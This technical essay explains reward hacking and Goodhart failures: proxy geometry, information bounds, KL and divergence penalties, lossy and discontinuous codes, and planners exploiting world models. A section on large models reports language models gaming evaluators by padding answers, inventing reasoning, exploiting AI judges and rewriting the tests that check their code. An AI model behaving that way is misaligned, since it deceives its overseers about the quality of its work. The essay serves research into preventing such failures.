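A policy's expected total reward is the sum of its visit counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. A visit count is the expected number of times the policy takes a given action in a given state, with later visits discounted. Each policy is therefore a point in a space of visit counts, and each reward function gives a direction in that space, the one in which its total rises fastest. Suppose the proxy points north and the true reward points north-east. A long step west combined with a short step north then raises the proxy total and lowers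 the true one. Such a step exists whenever the two directions differ, and an agent free to vary its policy in every way can take it.

This is why the theorem requires the set of policies to contain an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy that differs from it slightly in any state. If only a few policies are available, there may be no step between them that points in a harmful direction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of the result for finite sets. If the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line, every true reward has a non-trivial unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to it. This guarantees that such a proxy exists, but a designer's proxy may not be one. The paper also proves a similar impossibility result for errors in world models, but finds no matching guarantee for finite sets in that case.

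*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired proxy is unhackable on a set of only two policies, the proxy's optimal policy and a reference policy. Optimising the proxy fully therefore can't produce a policy worse than the reference under the true reward, but the guarantee doesn't cover any other policy.

The impossibility theorem does not apply directly to policies that depend only on a compressed code. Such policies cannot vary freely in every state, so the set of them contains no open subset of the full policy space. The proxy reward can still be hackable over this set, as the single heater shows.

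Unhackability is also a very strict standard. A proxy is hackable if even one switch from one policy to another raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward by as little as a millionth. The definition does not depend on how large the loss is or whether an optimiser will ever encounter it.

### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Karwowski and colleagues' experiments found a drop in true reward in 19.3% of cases. They use the same geometry to explain the path of optimisation. With finitely many states and actions, the visit counts of all possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces. Each corner belongs to a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given state. They remove the parts of each reward that cannot affect the ranking of policies, then measure the angle between the proxy and true rewards. An angle of zero means the rewards rank all policies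 identically.

An optimiser that starts inside the shape and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest first moves straight along the proxy's direction. If this is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction, both rewards rise. When the optimiser reaches a face, it has to turn and continue along it. The new direction may be more than 90 degrees from the true reward's, in which case the true reward starts to fall. At each further face the path turns again, the proxy rises more slowly, and the true reward is more likely to fall. A fall is less likely when the angle between the two rewards is small, and some paths never turn in a direction that lowers the true reward.

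The experiments produced 30,400 data points, with ten proxies in each run. The environments included grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, random environments with up to 512 states, and branching trees.

The geometry also yields a rule for stopping early. Suppose the designers know that the angle between the rewards is at most θ. They should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of movement in visit counts falls below sin θ times its steepest possible rate. For θ = 30°, this means stopping when the gain falls below half the steepest rate. Beyond this point, the path is more than 60 degrees from the proxy, so some reward within 30 degrees of the proxy is more than 90 degrees from the path and would fall. (The pseudocode in the paper has the inequality reversed, but its formal result gives the rule described here.)

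The rule prevented a drop in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It guards against every true reward that the angle allows, so it often stops while the actual true reward is still rising. The loss was smaller for small angles.

The designers also have to know θ. If their estimate is too low, the rule may give no protection. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ by evaluating the true reward directly, for example through expert judgement. With a compressed code, the experts would have to inspect the states rather than the code, because the code may hide the details that separate the two rewards.

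### How much information a safe proxy requires

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that knows how its environment works and never stops early. It fully maximises a proxy reward that the designers fixed before the agent learned about that environment. The true reward depends only on outcomes and lies between −1 and 1.

Marklund and colleagues compare a robot that has an untrained controller with a superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen reward. The untrained robot will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The superintelligent robot is dangerous because it is competent at pursuing the wrong goal, and it could rearrange the world to suit that goal. They call an outcome catastrophic when the expected true reward falls below a threshold v, set between the levels expected from these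 two robots.

Their main theorem gives the least information about the true reward r that a safe proxy g must contain:

information in g about r ≥ D(v, e) / p

Here e is the average true reward from maximising the best reward chosen without any information, plus half its standard deviation. The number p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome, averaged over possible environments. D measures how far v is from e, in bits:

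D(v, e) = v log₂(v/e) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − e))

With v = 0.5 and e = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. Designers who supplied this information by choosing between pairs of options would need to make at least 2.3 billion choices, since each choice provides at most one bit. The bound divides D by p because the agent may be unable to reach a particular safe outcome, so the proxy must identify enough others.

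Marklund and colleagues give much larger estimates for an AI system that maintains a company's software. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. These estimates are illustrative. The number of bits needed to identify some safe outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are. Identifying one would take a terabyte if only about one outcome in 2 to the power of eight trillion were safe, and the paper doesn't establish that safe outcomes are that rare.

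The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, even when the outcomes are nearly identical. An extension groups outcomes into cells, with one true reward per cell and independent rewards across cells. These cells resemble fibres on which the true reward is constant. If similar outcomes are equally reachable and the environment is deterministic, grouping them does not raise p, so that part of the bound stays just as large. Real preferences probably also carry over between cells, which neither version of the theorem allows for.

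### Reward hacking as a result of compression

The theorems so far concern abstract agents. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, apply the idea of a lossy reward to language models. Developers often train these models against a reward model, a network that learns to predict which of two answers people prefer, or against an automatic check of the final answer. Wang and colleagues' Proxy Compression Hypothesis treats all such evaluators as compressions of a richer objective. If z contains everything that matters about an answer y to a prompt x, the evaluator's score is

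e(x, y) = C(z; x, y)

where C maps different kinds of behaviour to the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated argument can both earn full marks. They then belong to what Wang and colleagues call an equivalence class, which corresponds to a fibre.

According to the hypothesis, reward hacking results from this compression and two other factors. The first is that training pushes the model towards answers that score well without being good, because producing them is easier than doing the task properly. The second is that when developers update the model and the evaluator together, the updates can leave both with the same blind spots instead of removing them.

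Wang and colleagues classify the resulting behaviour by what the model exploits. The model may pad its answers because length correlated with high ratings, invent reasoning to support a guessed answer, exploit an AI judge's weaknesses, or rewrite the tests that check its code.

Such classes certainly exist, since a check of the final answer alone ignores the reasoning behind it. Wang and colleagues argue for their broader hypothesis but offer no theorem or experiment of their own that isolates compression from the other two forces. They also argue that hacking escalates from padding to tampering as models grow more capable, which would need separate evidence.

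They partly blame the reduction of human values to a single number, but the true reward is also a single number, so that reduction alone need not lose anything important.

Experiments by other researchers are consistent with the hypothesis. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) trained language models against learned reward models and scored the results with a separate "gold standard" reward. According to Karwowski and colleagues, performance followed a Goodhart curve, which was less pronounced with larger reward models and more training data. A larger reward model may compress less, but more data can also reduce ordinary estimation errors, so this result does not show that compression is the cause.

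### Conditions that limit the loss

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that severe failure is plausibly the default under strong optimisation. They think the errors in a real proxy are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for avoiding it, and that nobody can tell in advance at what point further optimisation will cause it. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. The strength of this argument depends on how narrow the conditions are, and several of them are now known precisely.

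When optimising a proxy reward, developers commonly penalise a language model for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the effect of this penalty depends on the tails of the proxy's error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

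Suppose the proxy's error has a heavy tail, exceeding t with probability 1/t³ for t of at least 1. A policy can choose outputs with errors above a million one time in a thousand. This raises the expected proxy score by more than 1,000, at a KL divergence of only about 0.034. If the errors are unrelated to the true utility, the true utility doesn't improve. With normally distributed errors, the same divergence can raise the average error by at most 0.26 standard deviations.

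When the proxy's error is light-tailed, the true utility can keep rising as the proxy is optimised. For example, if the true utility and the error are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, then on average half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. Kwa and colleagues prove a more general version of this result and report that the reward models they measured were consistent with light-tailed errors.

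Light tails are not enough on their own, however. Any error with a fixed limit is light-tailed. This includes the error in a proxy for the share of comfortable rooms, which can still be as large as the scale allows. Much also depends on the error being independent of utility, and there is no reason to expect that when a code drops something people care about.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a different condition, namely that the proxy and the true reward are correlated in the situations the reference policy visits. Measure each reward in standard deviations from its average under that policy, and let ρ be their correlation, which must be positive. The proxy then equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. Let D be the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared relative change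 in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of the remainder can shift by at most √D. It follows that

gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy − √((1 − ρ²)D)] / ρ

With ρ = 0.8, D = 1 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the true reward must rise by at least half a standard deviation. If the proxy gains only half a standard deviation with the same D, the true reward may fall, but by no more than an eighth of a standard deviation. The guarantee no longer holds if the agent enters states that the reference policy never visits, because D is then infinite. Laidlaw and colleagues report that, in four realistic settings, penalising this divergence prevented reward hacking better than the usual KL penalty on actions.

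For a compressed world model, the bound holds only if the divergence D covers the details that affect the true reward. If the designers compare only how often each code occurs, a policy can change the states within a fibre without penalty. In the two-room building, moving from (20, 20) to (10, 30) leaves the mean unchanged, so the divergence between codes is zero while the true reward drops by 100.

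Taylor's quantilizer (2016) avoids this difficulty by limiting the choice of actions. It ranks the actions of a familiar policy by their proxy scores and picks at random from, for example, the best tenth. No action then becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the familiar policy, so the expected value of any non-negative measure of harm can rise at most tenfold. This holds even if the harm depends on details missing from the code. However, the agent gives up the benefit of unfamiliar actions.

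Marklund and colleagues also prove a result in favour of limited optimisation. However little information the designers can convey, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure give a better expected result than acting without information, provided that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in value. The proof shows that a suitable level exists, but not how to find it for a given proxy.

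Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell avoid the loss by changing their assumptions in two ways. First, if the robot keeps every omitted attribute constant, the designers can choose a proxy that matches the true utility exactly. Second, the designers can replace the proxy as conditions change, each time including the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. Small steps then increase true utility, as long as the robot never sacrifices an omitted attribute without gaining something in the proxy. If the robot holds omitted attributes constant and the designers also keep updating the proxy, the process converges to the best feasible state, given a suitable choice of attributes.

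Neth objects that these remedies require people to measure what they could not measure in the first place. He proposes instead that people stop optimising the proxy as soon as the true utility starts to fall, and then look for a better one. They would then need to know only whether things were getting better or worse, although this too can be hard to judge, and the effects may be delayed. In the four-room building, occupants who noticed the change immediately would stop the heater after 10 degrees, with the true reward at −75. If their complaints took effect only 20 degrees later, the true reward would have fallen to −175.

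## How small changes in a code become large changes in the state

An encoder that merges no states can still cause problems if its code distorts distances. A small change in the state may change the code a lot, and a simple proxy would then give neighbouring states very different scores. Very different states may also have similar codes, so that a slight error in the code makes the reward badly wrong.

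### Continuity and the Lipschitz constant

A map is continuous if its output changes as little as one likes whenever its input changes little enough. A continuous map has no jumps, but it can be extremely steep. The Lipschitz constant measures steepness. It is the largest factor by which a map f can stretch the distance between two points, so if the constant is L, then for any inputs a and b

|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ L |a − b|

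Steepness matters because codes always contain errors. Cohen, DeVore and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Stable Nonlinear Approximation*, name two sources of error in numerical work: the encoder receives a noisy, discretised version of its input, and the computer calculates the code only approximately. A world model adds a third source because it predicts later codes imperfectly from earlier ones.

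Suppose that a code is wrong by δ and that the decoder has Lipschitz constant L_D. Suppose also that even the right code reproduces the state only to within e. The decoded state is then wrong by at most L_D δ + e, a rule that Petrova and Wojtaszczyk (2021), in *Lipschitz widths*, prove in a general form. If the true reward has Lipschitz constant L_r, the reward of the decoded state is wrong by at most

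L_r (L_D δ + e)

The squashed thermometer code, tanh((s − 20)/5), shows how the factors multiply. For a single room, the true reward is −(s − 20)². Near 40 °C, the decoder multiplies a code error by about 3,700, and the reward changes by about 40 for each degree. A code error of 0.0001 therefore becomes a temperature error of about 0.37 degrees, which changes the reward by about 15. The Lipschitz constant describes only the steepest part of the range, and near 20 °C the same code error would hardly change the reward.

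A decoder's constant also depends on the scale of the code. Multiplying every code by 1,000 divides the decoder's constant by 1,000 and multiplies the encoder's by 1,000. Cohen and colleagues point out that this leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so a small decoder constant is meaningful only if the range of codes is fixed or the encoder's constant is also small.

Designers might hope to avoid a steep decoder by fitting a smooth proxy g directly to the codes. Suppose that two codes lie δ apart, that the true rewards of their states differ by Δ, and that g has Lipschitz constant L_g. The two proxy values can differ by at most L_g δ, so g is wrong about at least one of the states by at least

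(Δ − L_g δ)/2

When δ = 0, this is the bound for two states that share a code. A smooth proxy therefore gives two very close codes almost the same value, and a proxy steep enough to give them clearly different values also magnifies any error in the code.

### A compass heading stored as a number

The obvious code for a ship's heading is its angle in degrees, from 0 up to 360. Headings of 359.9 and 0.1 degrees are only 0.2 degrees apart, but their codes differ by 359.8. The round temperature dial had the opposite defect, because it gave nearly the same code to a chilly room and a dangerously hot one.

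Suppose the ship should point north. The true reward is minus the angle between its heading and north, and the proxy is minus the number. At a heading of 0.1 degrees, both rewards are −0.1. At 359.9 degrees, the true reward is still −0.1, but the proxy is −359.9, which is lower than the −180 it gives a ship pointing due south. A controller that starts at 359.9 degrees and makes small turns that raise the proxy will turn left through west, south and east. The proxy rises throughout the turn, while the true reward falls to −180 at south before it recovers.

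A one-degree change in the code always changes the heading by one degree, so the decoder does not cause the problem here. If the designer scores each heading by the smaller of its code and 360 minus its code, to account for the scale wrapping around, the proxy matches the true reward exactly.

A neural network that estimates a ship's heading in degrees from a camera image usually computes a continuous function, and the view changes continuously as the ship turns. If the network is right at 359.9 degrees and at 0.1 degrees, its output has to pass through every value between them, including 180, while the ship turns by 0.2 degrees. At some heading within a tenth of a degree of north, it therefore reports that the ship is facing due south. *On Representation of 3D Rotation in the Context of Deep Learning* (2024) describes how, during training, the network receives large penalties for answers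 that are nearly right and keeps adjusting towards other wrong values.

Encoding the heading as two numbers, (cos θ, sin θ), removes the jump. The codes for 359.9 and 0.1 degrees are then about 0.0035 apart, and the code changes smoothly all the way round the circle. However, some pairs of numbers don't correspond to any heading. If the proxy is the first number in the pair, its highest value for a real heading is 1, at north, but a planner that searches over all pairs could choose (3, 0), which scores 3. Dividing each pair by its length before scoring it prevents any score above 1.

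### Two coordinates packed into one number

A single number can encode both coordinates of a point in a square, up to a fixed number of decimal places. Suppose a state consists of two coordinates, x and y, each ranging from 0.0000 to 0.9999. The code takes digits from x and y in turn, so x = 0.1234 and y = 0.5678 become 0.15263748. Each of the 100 million states has its own code, and separating the digits recovers both coordinates.

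The neighbouring codes 0.49999999 and 0.50000000 stand for the states (0.4999, 0.9999) and (0.5, 0). If the true reward equals y, it falls from 0.9999 to 0 when the code increases by 0.00000001. Storing the code can cause this drop, because the 32-bit numbers common in neural networks round 0.49999999 to 0.5.

A smooth proxy does not help, because any proxy with a Lipschitz constant of up to a million has an error of at least 0.49 on one of these two states. The encoder also spreads nearby states apart. The states (0.4999, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) are 0.0001 apart, but their codes are about 0.09 apart.

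Most codes in this scheme are much less fragile. Adding one unit in the last place makes y collapse completely only if the last seven digits are all nines, which is true of one code in ten million. Random tests would probably miss such codes. A planner that maximises y, however, chooses among the 10,000 codes whose y digits are all nines, and about one in 1,000 of those is fragile. Optimising the reward therefore makes a fragile code 10,000 times as likely as random selection does, even though the reward doesn't depend on fragility.

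### What continuous codes cannot do

Two theorems in topology, the study of properties that survive continuous deformation, limit how much a code can improve on interleaved digits.

L. E. J. Brouwer proved the theorem of invariance of domain in 1912. It implies that no continuous one-to-one map takes an open region of n dimensions, meaning one with some room in every direction around each of its points, into a space of fewer dimensions. If the states fill such a region, a continuous encoder that uses fewer than n numbers must therefore give the same code to some different states.

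The merged states can be as far apart as opposite points on a sphere. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, every continuous map from the n-sphere to n-dimensional space sends some pair of opposite points to the same point. The n-sphere is the surface of a ball in n + 1 dimensions, so the 1-sphere is a circle and the 2-sphere is the surface of an ordinary ball.

We can see why this is true for a circle in the two-room building. On a graph of the two temperatures, the states 10 units from (20, 20) form a circle. Under any continuous one-number code, a state's code minus the opposite state's code changes continuously around the circle and reverses sign halfway round. This difference must therefore be zero somewhere on the way, so two opposite states, 20 units apart on the graph, share a code.

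The same holds for larger codes. If the states include a ball of radius R with more dimensions than the code has numbers, every continuous encoder gives the same code to some two states that are 2R apart. Choosing a different continuous encoder can change which states share a code, but it cannot ensure that only nearly identical states do.

The theorem does not guarantee that the merged states have different rewards. If the code is the mean temperature, the opposite states that share a code are about (27.1, 12.9) and (12.9, 27.1), and the building's true reward is −50 for both. But the left room is about 14 degrees warmer in the first state, which would matter to an owner who cared only about that room.

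An encoder that compresses a full region of states must either merge some of them or be discontinuous. A discontinuous encoder separates some neighbouring states, as the interleaved digits do.

Continuity of the decoder is easier to achieve. In 1890, Giuseppe Peano constructed a continuous curve that passes through every point of a square, which gives a continuous decoder from one number to two. The curve visits some points more than once, and no continuous encoder can choose one code for each point. On a later version by David Hilbert, changing the code by one part in a hundred million moves the state by at most a few ten-thousandths. With interleaved digits, the same change can move the state by almost 1. Even on Hilbert's curve, the movement can be about 10,000 times the change in the code, and this ratio grows without limit as the changes get smaller. *Analysis of the Decoder Width for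 Parametric Partial Differential Equations* (2023) supports limiting the decoder's Lipschitz constant, which bounds this ratio, because the set of decoded states may otherwise resemble a space-filling curve.

### The cost of using fewer numbers

The topological theorems concern codes of unlimited precision. Computers store finitely many digits, and a code consisting of one number can give each state in a finite list its own value. A counting argument also covers finite precision, because it allows the decoder a small error.

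Suppose that a state has n coordinates and a code has m, all between −1 and 1, and that distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate. The decoder has Lipschitz constant L, and every state is within e of the decoder's output for some code.

Divide the space of codes into cells of width about e/L. There are about (L/e)ᵐ of these cells. The decoder can stretch a cell to a width of at most about e, so each cell covers a patch of states about that wide. Covering the whole n-dimensional cube takes about (1/e)ⁿ patches. It follows that

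(L/e)ᵐ ≥ (1/e)ⁿ, and therefore L ≥ e^(1 − n/m)

apart from constant factors. For states with ten coordinates, the formula gives these orders of magnitude:

| Numbers in the code | L for e = 0.1 | L for e = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 1 | 1 billion | 1 billion billion |

The constant factors in this bound are large. Petrova and Wojtaszczyk prove a version that includes them. For ten coordinates, two code numbers and e = 0.1, the guaranteed minimum is then about 104 instead of 10,000.

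We can build a decoder with a constant of 10,000 by marking ten values on each coordinate, 0.2 apart, so that every state is within 0.1 of a marked point. The first five coordinates then have 100,000 marked combinations, and a route that runs back and forth through them can visit them all in steps of 0.2. The first code number traces this route, and the second traces the same kind of route through the other five coordinates. Each route has 99,999 steps of length 0.2, and its code number has a range of length 2, so the decoder stretches distances by about 10,000. The smallest constant that works is therefore between 104 and 10,000.

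Designers can lower the constant by accepting more merging. If they limit the stretching to 100 in the same example, the formula (again without constant factors) gives an error e of about 0.32 instead of 0.1. The bound applies to any encoder, continuous or not, because the argument only uses the decoder. *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces* (2026) likewise distinguishes measures that require only a stable decoder from stricter ones that also require a stable encoder. It still uses Petrova and Wojtaszczyk's lower bounds as a benchmark for numerically reliable methods.

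The bound is about recovering the whole state, so it does not apply to a code that keeps only the details the reward depends on.

### Rotations in three dimensions

Orientation in space is a practical case where one coordinate per degree of freedom is too few. An aircraft's orientation has three degrees of freedom: heading, pitch and roll. Engineers commonly describe it with three such angles, called Euler angles, or with four numbers called a quaternion.

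Zhou, Barnes and colleagues (2018), in *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks*, call a representation continuous if the encoder is continuous and the decoder recovers every original rotation exactly. They show that three-dimensional rotations have no continuous representation in four or fewer dimensions. The proof uses the known result that the space of rotations can be mapped continuously into five-dimensional space without two rotations sharing a point, but not into four-dimensional space. Euler angles jump in the same way as the ship's heading. With quaternions, every rotation has two codes, one the negative of the other, and any rule for choosing between them has to jump from one to the other somewhere.

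Zhou and colleagues also construct continuous codes. A rotation is usually written as a table of nine numbers whose three columns are perpendicular arrows of length 1. Their six-number code drops the third column. The decoder scales the first column to length 1, removes the part of the second column that points along the first, scales the remainder to length 1, and computes the third column as the arrow perpendicular to both. A further projection reduces the code to five numbers.

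In the simplest experiment, a neural network turned rotation matrices into codes of each kind, and fixed formulas turned the codes back into rotations. With Euler angles, quaternions and a third common code, most errors on 100,000 test rotations were below 25 degrees, but some reached 180 degrees. With the five- and six-number codes, no error exceeded 2 degrees.

In a second experiment, networks estimated the rotation of a set of points in the shape of an aeroplane. About 95% of the errors with the six-number code were below 5 degrees, while about 10% of those with Euler angles were above 25 degrees. The five-number code did worse than the six-number one, although both are continuous. Zhou and colleagues suspect that its extra projection distorts the signals the network learns from. If so, how steeply the rotation changes with the code matters even when the code is continuous.

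These errors matter when a reward depends on orientation. If a robot has to carry a glass upright and its code for the glass's orientation is wrong by 180 degrees, the proxy gives a high score for holding the glass upside down. A low average error would not rule this out, because most of the errors with the common codes were moderate.

Continuous codes for rotations can still fail. Xiang and Li (2020), in *Revisiting the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks*, agree that Euler angles and quaternions provably give completely wrong results for some inputs in certain problems, whatever the network or training method, but add that codes with more dimensions can also fail when the input is symmetric. For example, a plain rectangular card looks the same after half a turn. If a network has to report the card's angle from 0 to 180 degrees, the images at 0 and 180 degrees are identical,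 but the required output (cos θ, sin θ) changes from (1, 0) to (−1, 0). Xiang and Li propose combining several networks instead.

Some systems never reach the jump. A joint that cannot turn full circle, for example, doesn't need a code that covers the full circle. Zhou and colleagues mention an earlier robot control project that used Euler angles restricted to a range without discontinuities and achieved very low errors.

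### When data lie near a low-dimensional surface

The bounds so far assume that states fill a region in all its dimensions, but real data may not. A camera image of a clock with one hand may have a million pixels, but the angle of the hand determines all of them. The "manifold hypothesis" is that high-dimensional data, like these clock images, lie on or near a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions. If that surface has k dimensions, k replaces n in the counting bound, so a small code may be enough.

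Embedding theorems support this objection. Hassler Whitney proved in 1944 that every smooth k-dimensional surface fits into 2k-dimensional space without tearing or overlapping itself. A code of 2k numbers can therefore be continuous and one-to-one on the surface, however many pixels each image has. Whitney's theorem guarantees that two numbers are enough for the clock's hand and six for three-dimensional rotations. The minimums are two and five.

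Cohen and colleagues also show that the stretching can be limited. Suppose that 2ᵏ balls of radius e, measured in Euclidean distance, cover all the states that occur. Then some code with 26k numbers allows reconstruction to within 3e, with an encoder and a decoder that each stretch distances by at most a factor of 2. If about a million balls cover all the images a camera will ever take, then k = 20 and 520 numbers suffice. However, *Nonlinear manifold approximation using compositional polynomial networks* (2025) warns that the best nonlinear encoders may be difficult or even infeasible to compute, even when the theory requires them to be stable.

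Engineers often use codes with only about as many numbers as the surface has dimensions. An autoencoder, which is an encoder and a decoder trained together so that the decoder's output matches the encoder's input, can learn such a code. *Why should autoencoders work?* (Kvalheim and Sontag, 2023) proves that a k-number code can reconstruct a k-dimensional surface to any desired accuracy, except on an arbitrarily small set of states. That set can avoid any finite collection of training examples, so the training data may not reveal it.

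They also prove that the exceptional set cannot be empty if the surface is closed, like a circle or a sphere. For any continuous encoder and decoder, the largest error is at least the surface's "reach", the greatest distance from the surface within which every point in space has a single nearest point on it. A circle's reach is its radius. An autoencoder that compresses points on a circle of radius 1 to one number therefore makes an error of at least 1 somewhere, even if its average squared error is almost zero.

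Kvalheim and Sontag trained a network to compress two interlinked circles into one number, using 500 points from each. The network cut each circle open at one place. Its errors were small except near the two cuts, and repeated training gave different results. *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding*, a 2021 particle physics paper, explains why such errors could mislead physicists who treat poor reconstruction as a sign of something new. It finds regions where reconstruction is poor only because of the shape of the ordinary data.

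Making the bad region smaller requires a steeper map. Suppose the encoder and decoder together have a Lipschitz constant of L. The error then changes by at most L + 1 per unit of distance along the circle. It is at least 1 at the worst point, so it stays at 1/2 or more over a stretch of length at least 1/(L + 1). With L = 99, this minimum length is 0.01, or about 1/630 of the circle.

Surfaces with an edge don't always have this problem. Kvalheim and Sontag give the example of a line segment, where one number describes each point perfectly. Room temperatures between 15 and 55 °C form a segment, and so do the angles of a joint with limited movement.

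### When an optimiser leaves the surface

The guarantees of the embedding theorems hold only on the surface for which a code was built. In the two-room building with open doors and well-mixed air, the rooms are always equally warm, so all the states lie on a line. On this line, the mean temperature merges no states, and a decoder that sets both rooms to the mean makes no errors.

With the door closed and a heater in only one room, the controller can reach (10, 30), but the decoder still returns (20, 20). The surface matched the building's earlier behavior, and the controller's actions moved the building off it.

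The harm is limited as long as the state stays close to the surface. Let h be its distance from the nearest point on the surface, and let L_φ and L_D be the Lipschitz constants of the encoder and decoder. If the decoder is exact on the surface, the reconstructed state is wrong by at most

(L_φ L_D + 1)h

For the mean temperature, L_φ L_D is 1. The state (10, 30) is about 14 units from the line, so the bound allows an error of up to 28, and the actual error is 14. The bound requires an encoder that is continuous both on and off the surface. *Topological Constraints on Homeomorphic Auto-Encoding* (2018) proves that such an encoder is sometimes impossible. If the data form a closed loop and the encoder always returns a point on the same loop, the encoder must have a jump somewhere away from the data.

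For example, suppose an electronic compass has two sensors that measure the magnetic field in perpendicular directions. At heading θ, the readings are normally (cos θ, sin θ), and the encoder converts them into a direction by dividing the pair by its length. This works on the circle of normal readings. But if a nearby magnet almost cancels the field, the readings (0.001, 0) give north and (−0.001, 0) give south, so a disturbance of 0.002 reverses the heading.

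An engineer can sometimes detect that a state has left the surface by comparing the decoder's output with the observation. In the building, separate thermometers would show 10 and 30 °C where the decoder gives 20 and 20. A planner that works only with predicted codes cannot make this comparison, because no observation exists yet. Every code it considers decodes to two equally warm rooms, including the code for the plan that will leave one room at 10 °C and the other at 30 °C.

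## Experiments with learned encoders and world models

To show that a proxy reward fails, an experiment has to optimise a score computed from a code and then check the result without using the code. Many studies find a defect in an encoder or predictor that could mislead an optimiser, but don't optimise anything. Molecule design provided an early case in which optimising the score did produce a failure.

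### Searching for molecules in a code

Gómez-Bombarelli, Wei and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic Chemical Design Using a Data-Driven Continuous Representation of Molecules*, trained an autoencoder on about 250,000 drug-like molecules, written as text in a standard notation called SMILES. The encoder turned each string into a code of 196 numbers, and a separate model learned to predict the molecule's score from its code. The score was five times a measure of drug-likeness, minus a measure of how hard the molecule is to make. They then searched for codes with high predicted scores, and the decoder turned these codes back into strings.

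Removing a single character can make a SMILES string invalid. For example, C1CCCCC1 describes a ring of six carbon atoms, with the two 1s marking where the ring closes, and without the last 1 it no longer describes a molecule. The share of decoded strings that were valid ranged from 70% to less than 1%. Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues warned that an ordinary autoencoder can leave large "dead areas" in the code, and they added noise to the codes during training to fill them in. They also checked the output with standard chemistry software and discarded invalid strings. The search still found better molecules than random search or a genetic algorithm did, so the score was useful where the decoder produced valid molecules.

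Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato (2017), in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization for Automatic Chemical Design*, tested whether the search tended to choose codes from the dead areas. They decoded five sets of 50 codes, with 500 attempts per code. Codes farther from the training data produced valid molecules less often, and the codes chosen by the search did so least often. Far from the data, the decoder often returned methane, whose SMILES string is the single letter C.

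They then trained a network to predict whether a code would decode properly, and made the search multiply each code's expected gain by this probability. More than 80% of the codes from the new search decoded to "drug-like" molecules, compared with less than 5% for the old one. Here "drug-like" meant only that the string was valid and at least about five characters long. The new search found only slightly more distinct molecules, but the difference in quality was clearer. When the search maximised a drug-likeness score, its average new molecule ranked at the 79th percentile of the training data, compared with the 11th for the old one.

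This is a proxy failure, because the search optimised a score on codes and often produced no usable molecule. The constraint reduced that failure but did not correct the score. Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato point out that one common objective scores molecules higher the more readily they dissolve in oil rather than water, although a drug needs the balance between the two to fall within a certain range.

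SELFIES, a notation that Krenn and colleagues introduced in 2019, solved the validity problem because every SELFIES string describes a valid molecule. The decoder can still produce the wrong molecule, however. Suppose molecule A has a measured score of 0.9, but its code decodes to molecule B, which would score 0.4. The score model is trained to predict 0.9 for that code, so a search that selects the code gets B.

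*Time-Aware Latent Space Bayesian Optimization* (2026) still lists this mismatch as a recurring failure, and adds that updating the decoder can make it worse. To correct the mismatch, it searches for a code that decodes to the measured molecule, which requires no new measurements. *Latent Bayesian Optimization via Autoregressive Normalizing Flows* (2025) avoids the mismatch by using an encoder with an exact inverse, so each molecule's code decodes to that molecule.

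Even when a decoder exactly inverts its encoder, the distances between codes may not reflect how similar the inputs are. *HiBBO* (2025) notes that an autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs well without preserving the geometric relationships between them, so the score model may generalise between dissimilar molecules. *Return of the Latent Space COWBOYS* (2025) therefore fits its score model to the molecules themselves instead of their codes, so distortions in the codes no longer affect the score.

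### Planners that exploit their own world model

The same problem can arise when a planner searches for actions. Several recent world models plan towards a goal picture in the same way as TC-WM. The distance between the predicted final code and the goal's code is called the predicted cost. A common planner, the cross-entropy method (CEM), samples many random action sequences, keeps those with the lowest predicted cost, and samples the next round near them.

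Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran the CEM planner for 30 rounds of 300 action sequences and tested its plan in a simulator after every round. The world model was DINO-WM, which uses a pretrained image encoder. In the Wall task, an agent has to go through a door into another room. Over 148 problems, the success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling over the 30 rounds, even while success in the simulator declined, which is the pattern Goodhart's law describes.

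Tian and colleagues also count how many problems a planner solves at some round and then fails with its final plan. On Wall this happened to 64 of 122 solved problems, or 52%. In seven of the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner they tested, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems solved earlier. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. Some of these cases are probably due to luck, because a problem counts as solved if any one of 30 plans succeeds. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, the final plans failed on 16% of the problems solved earlier, but the overall success rate fell only from 68% at its best to 64%. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the drop on Wall.

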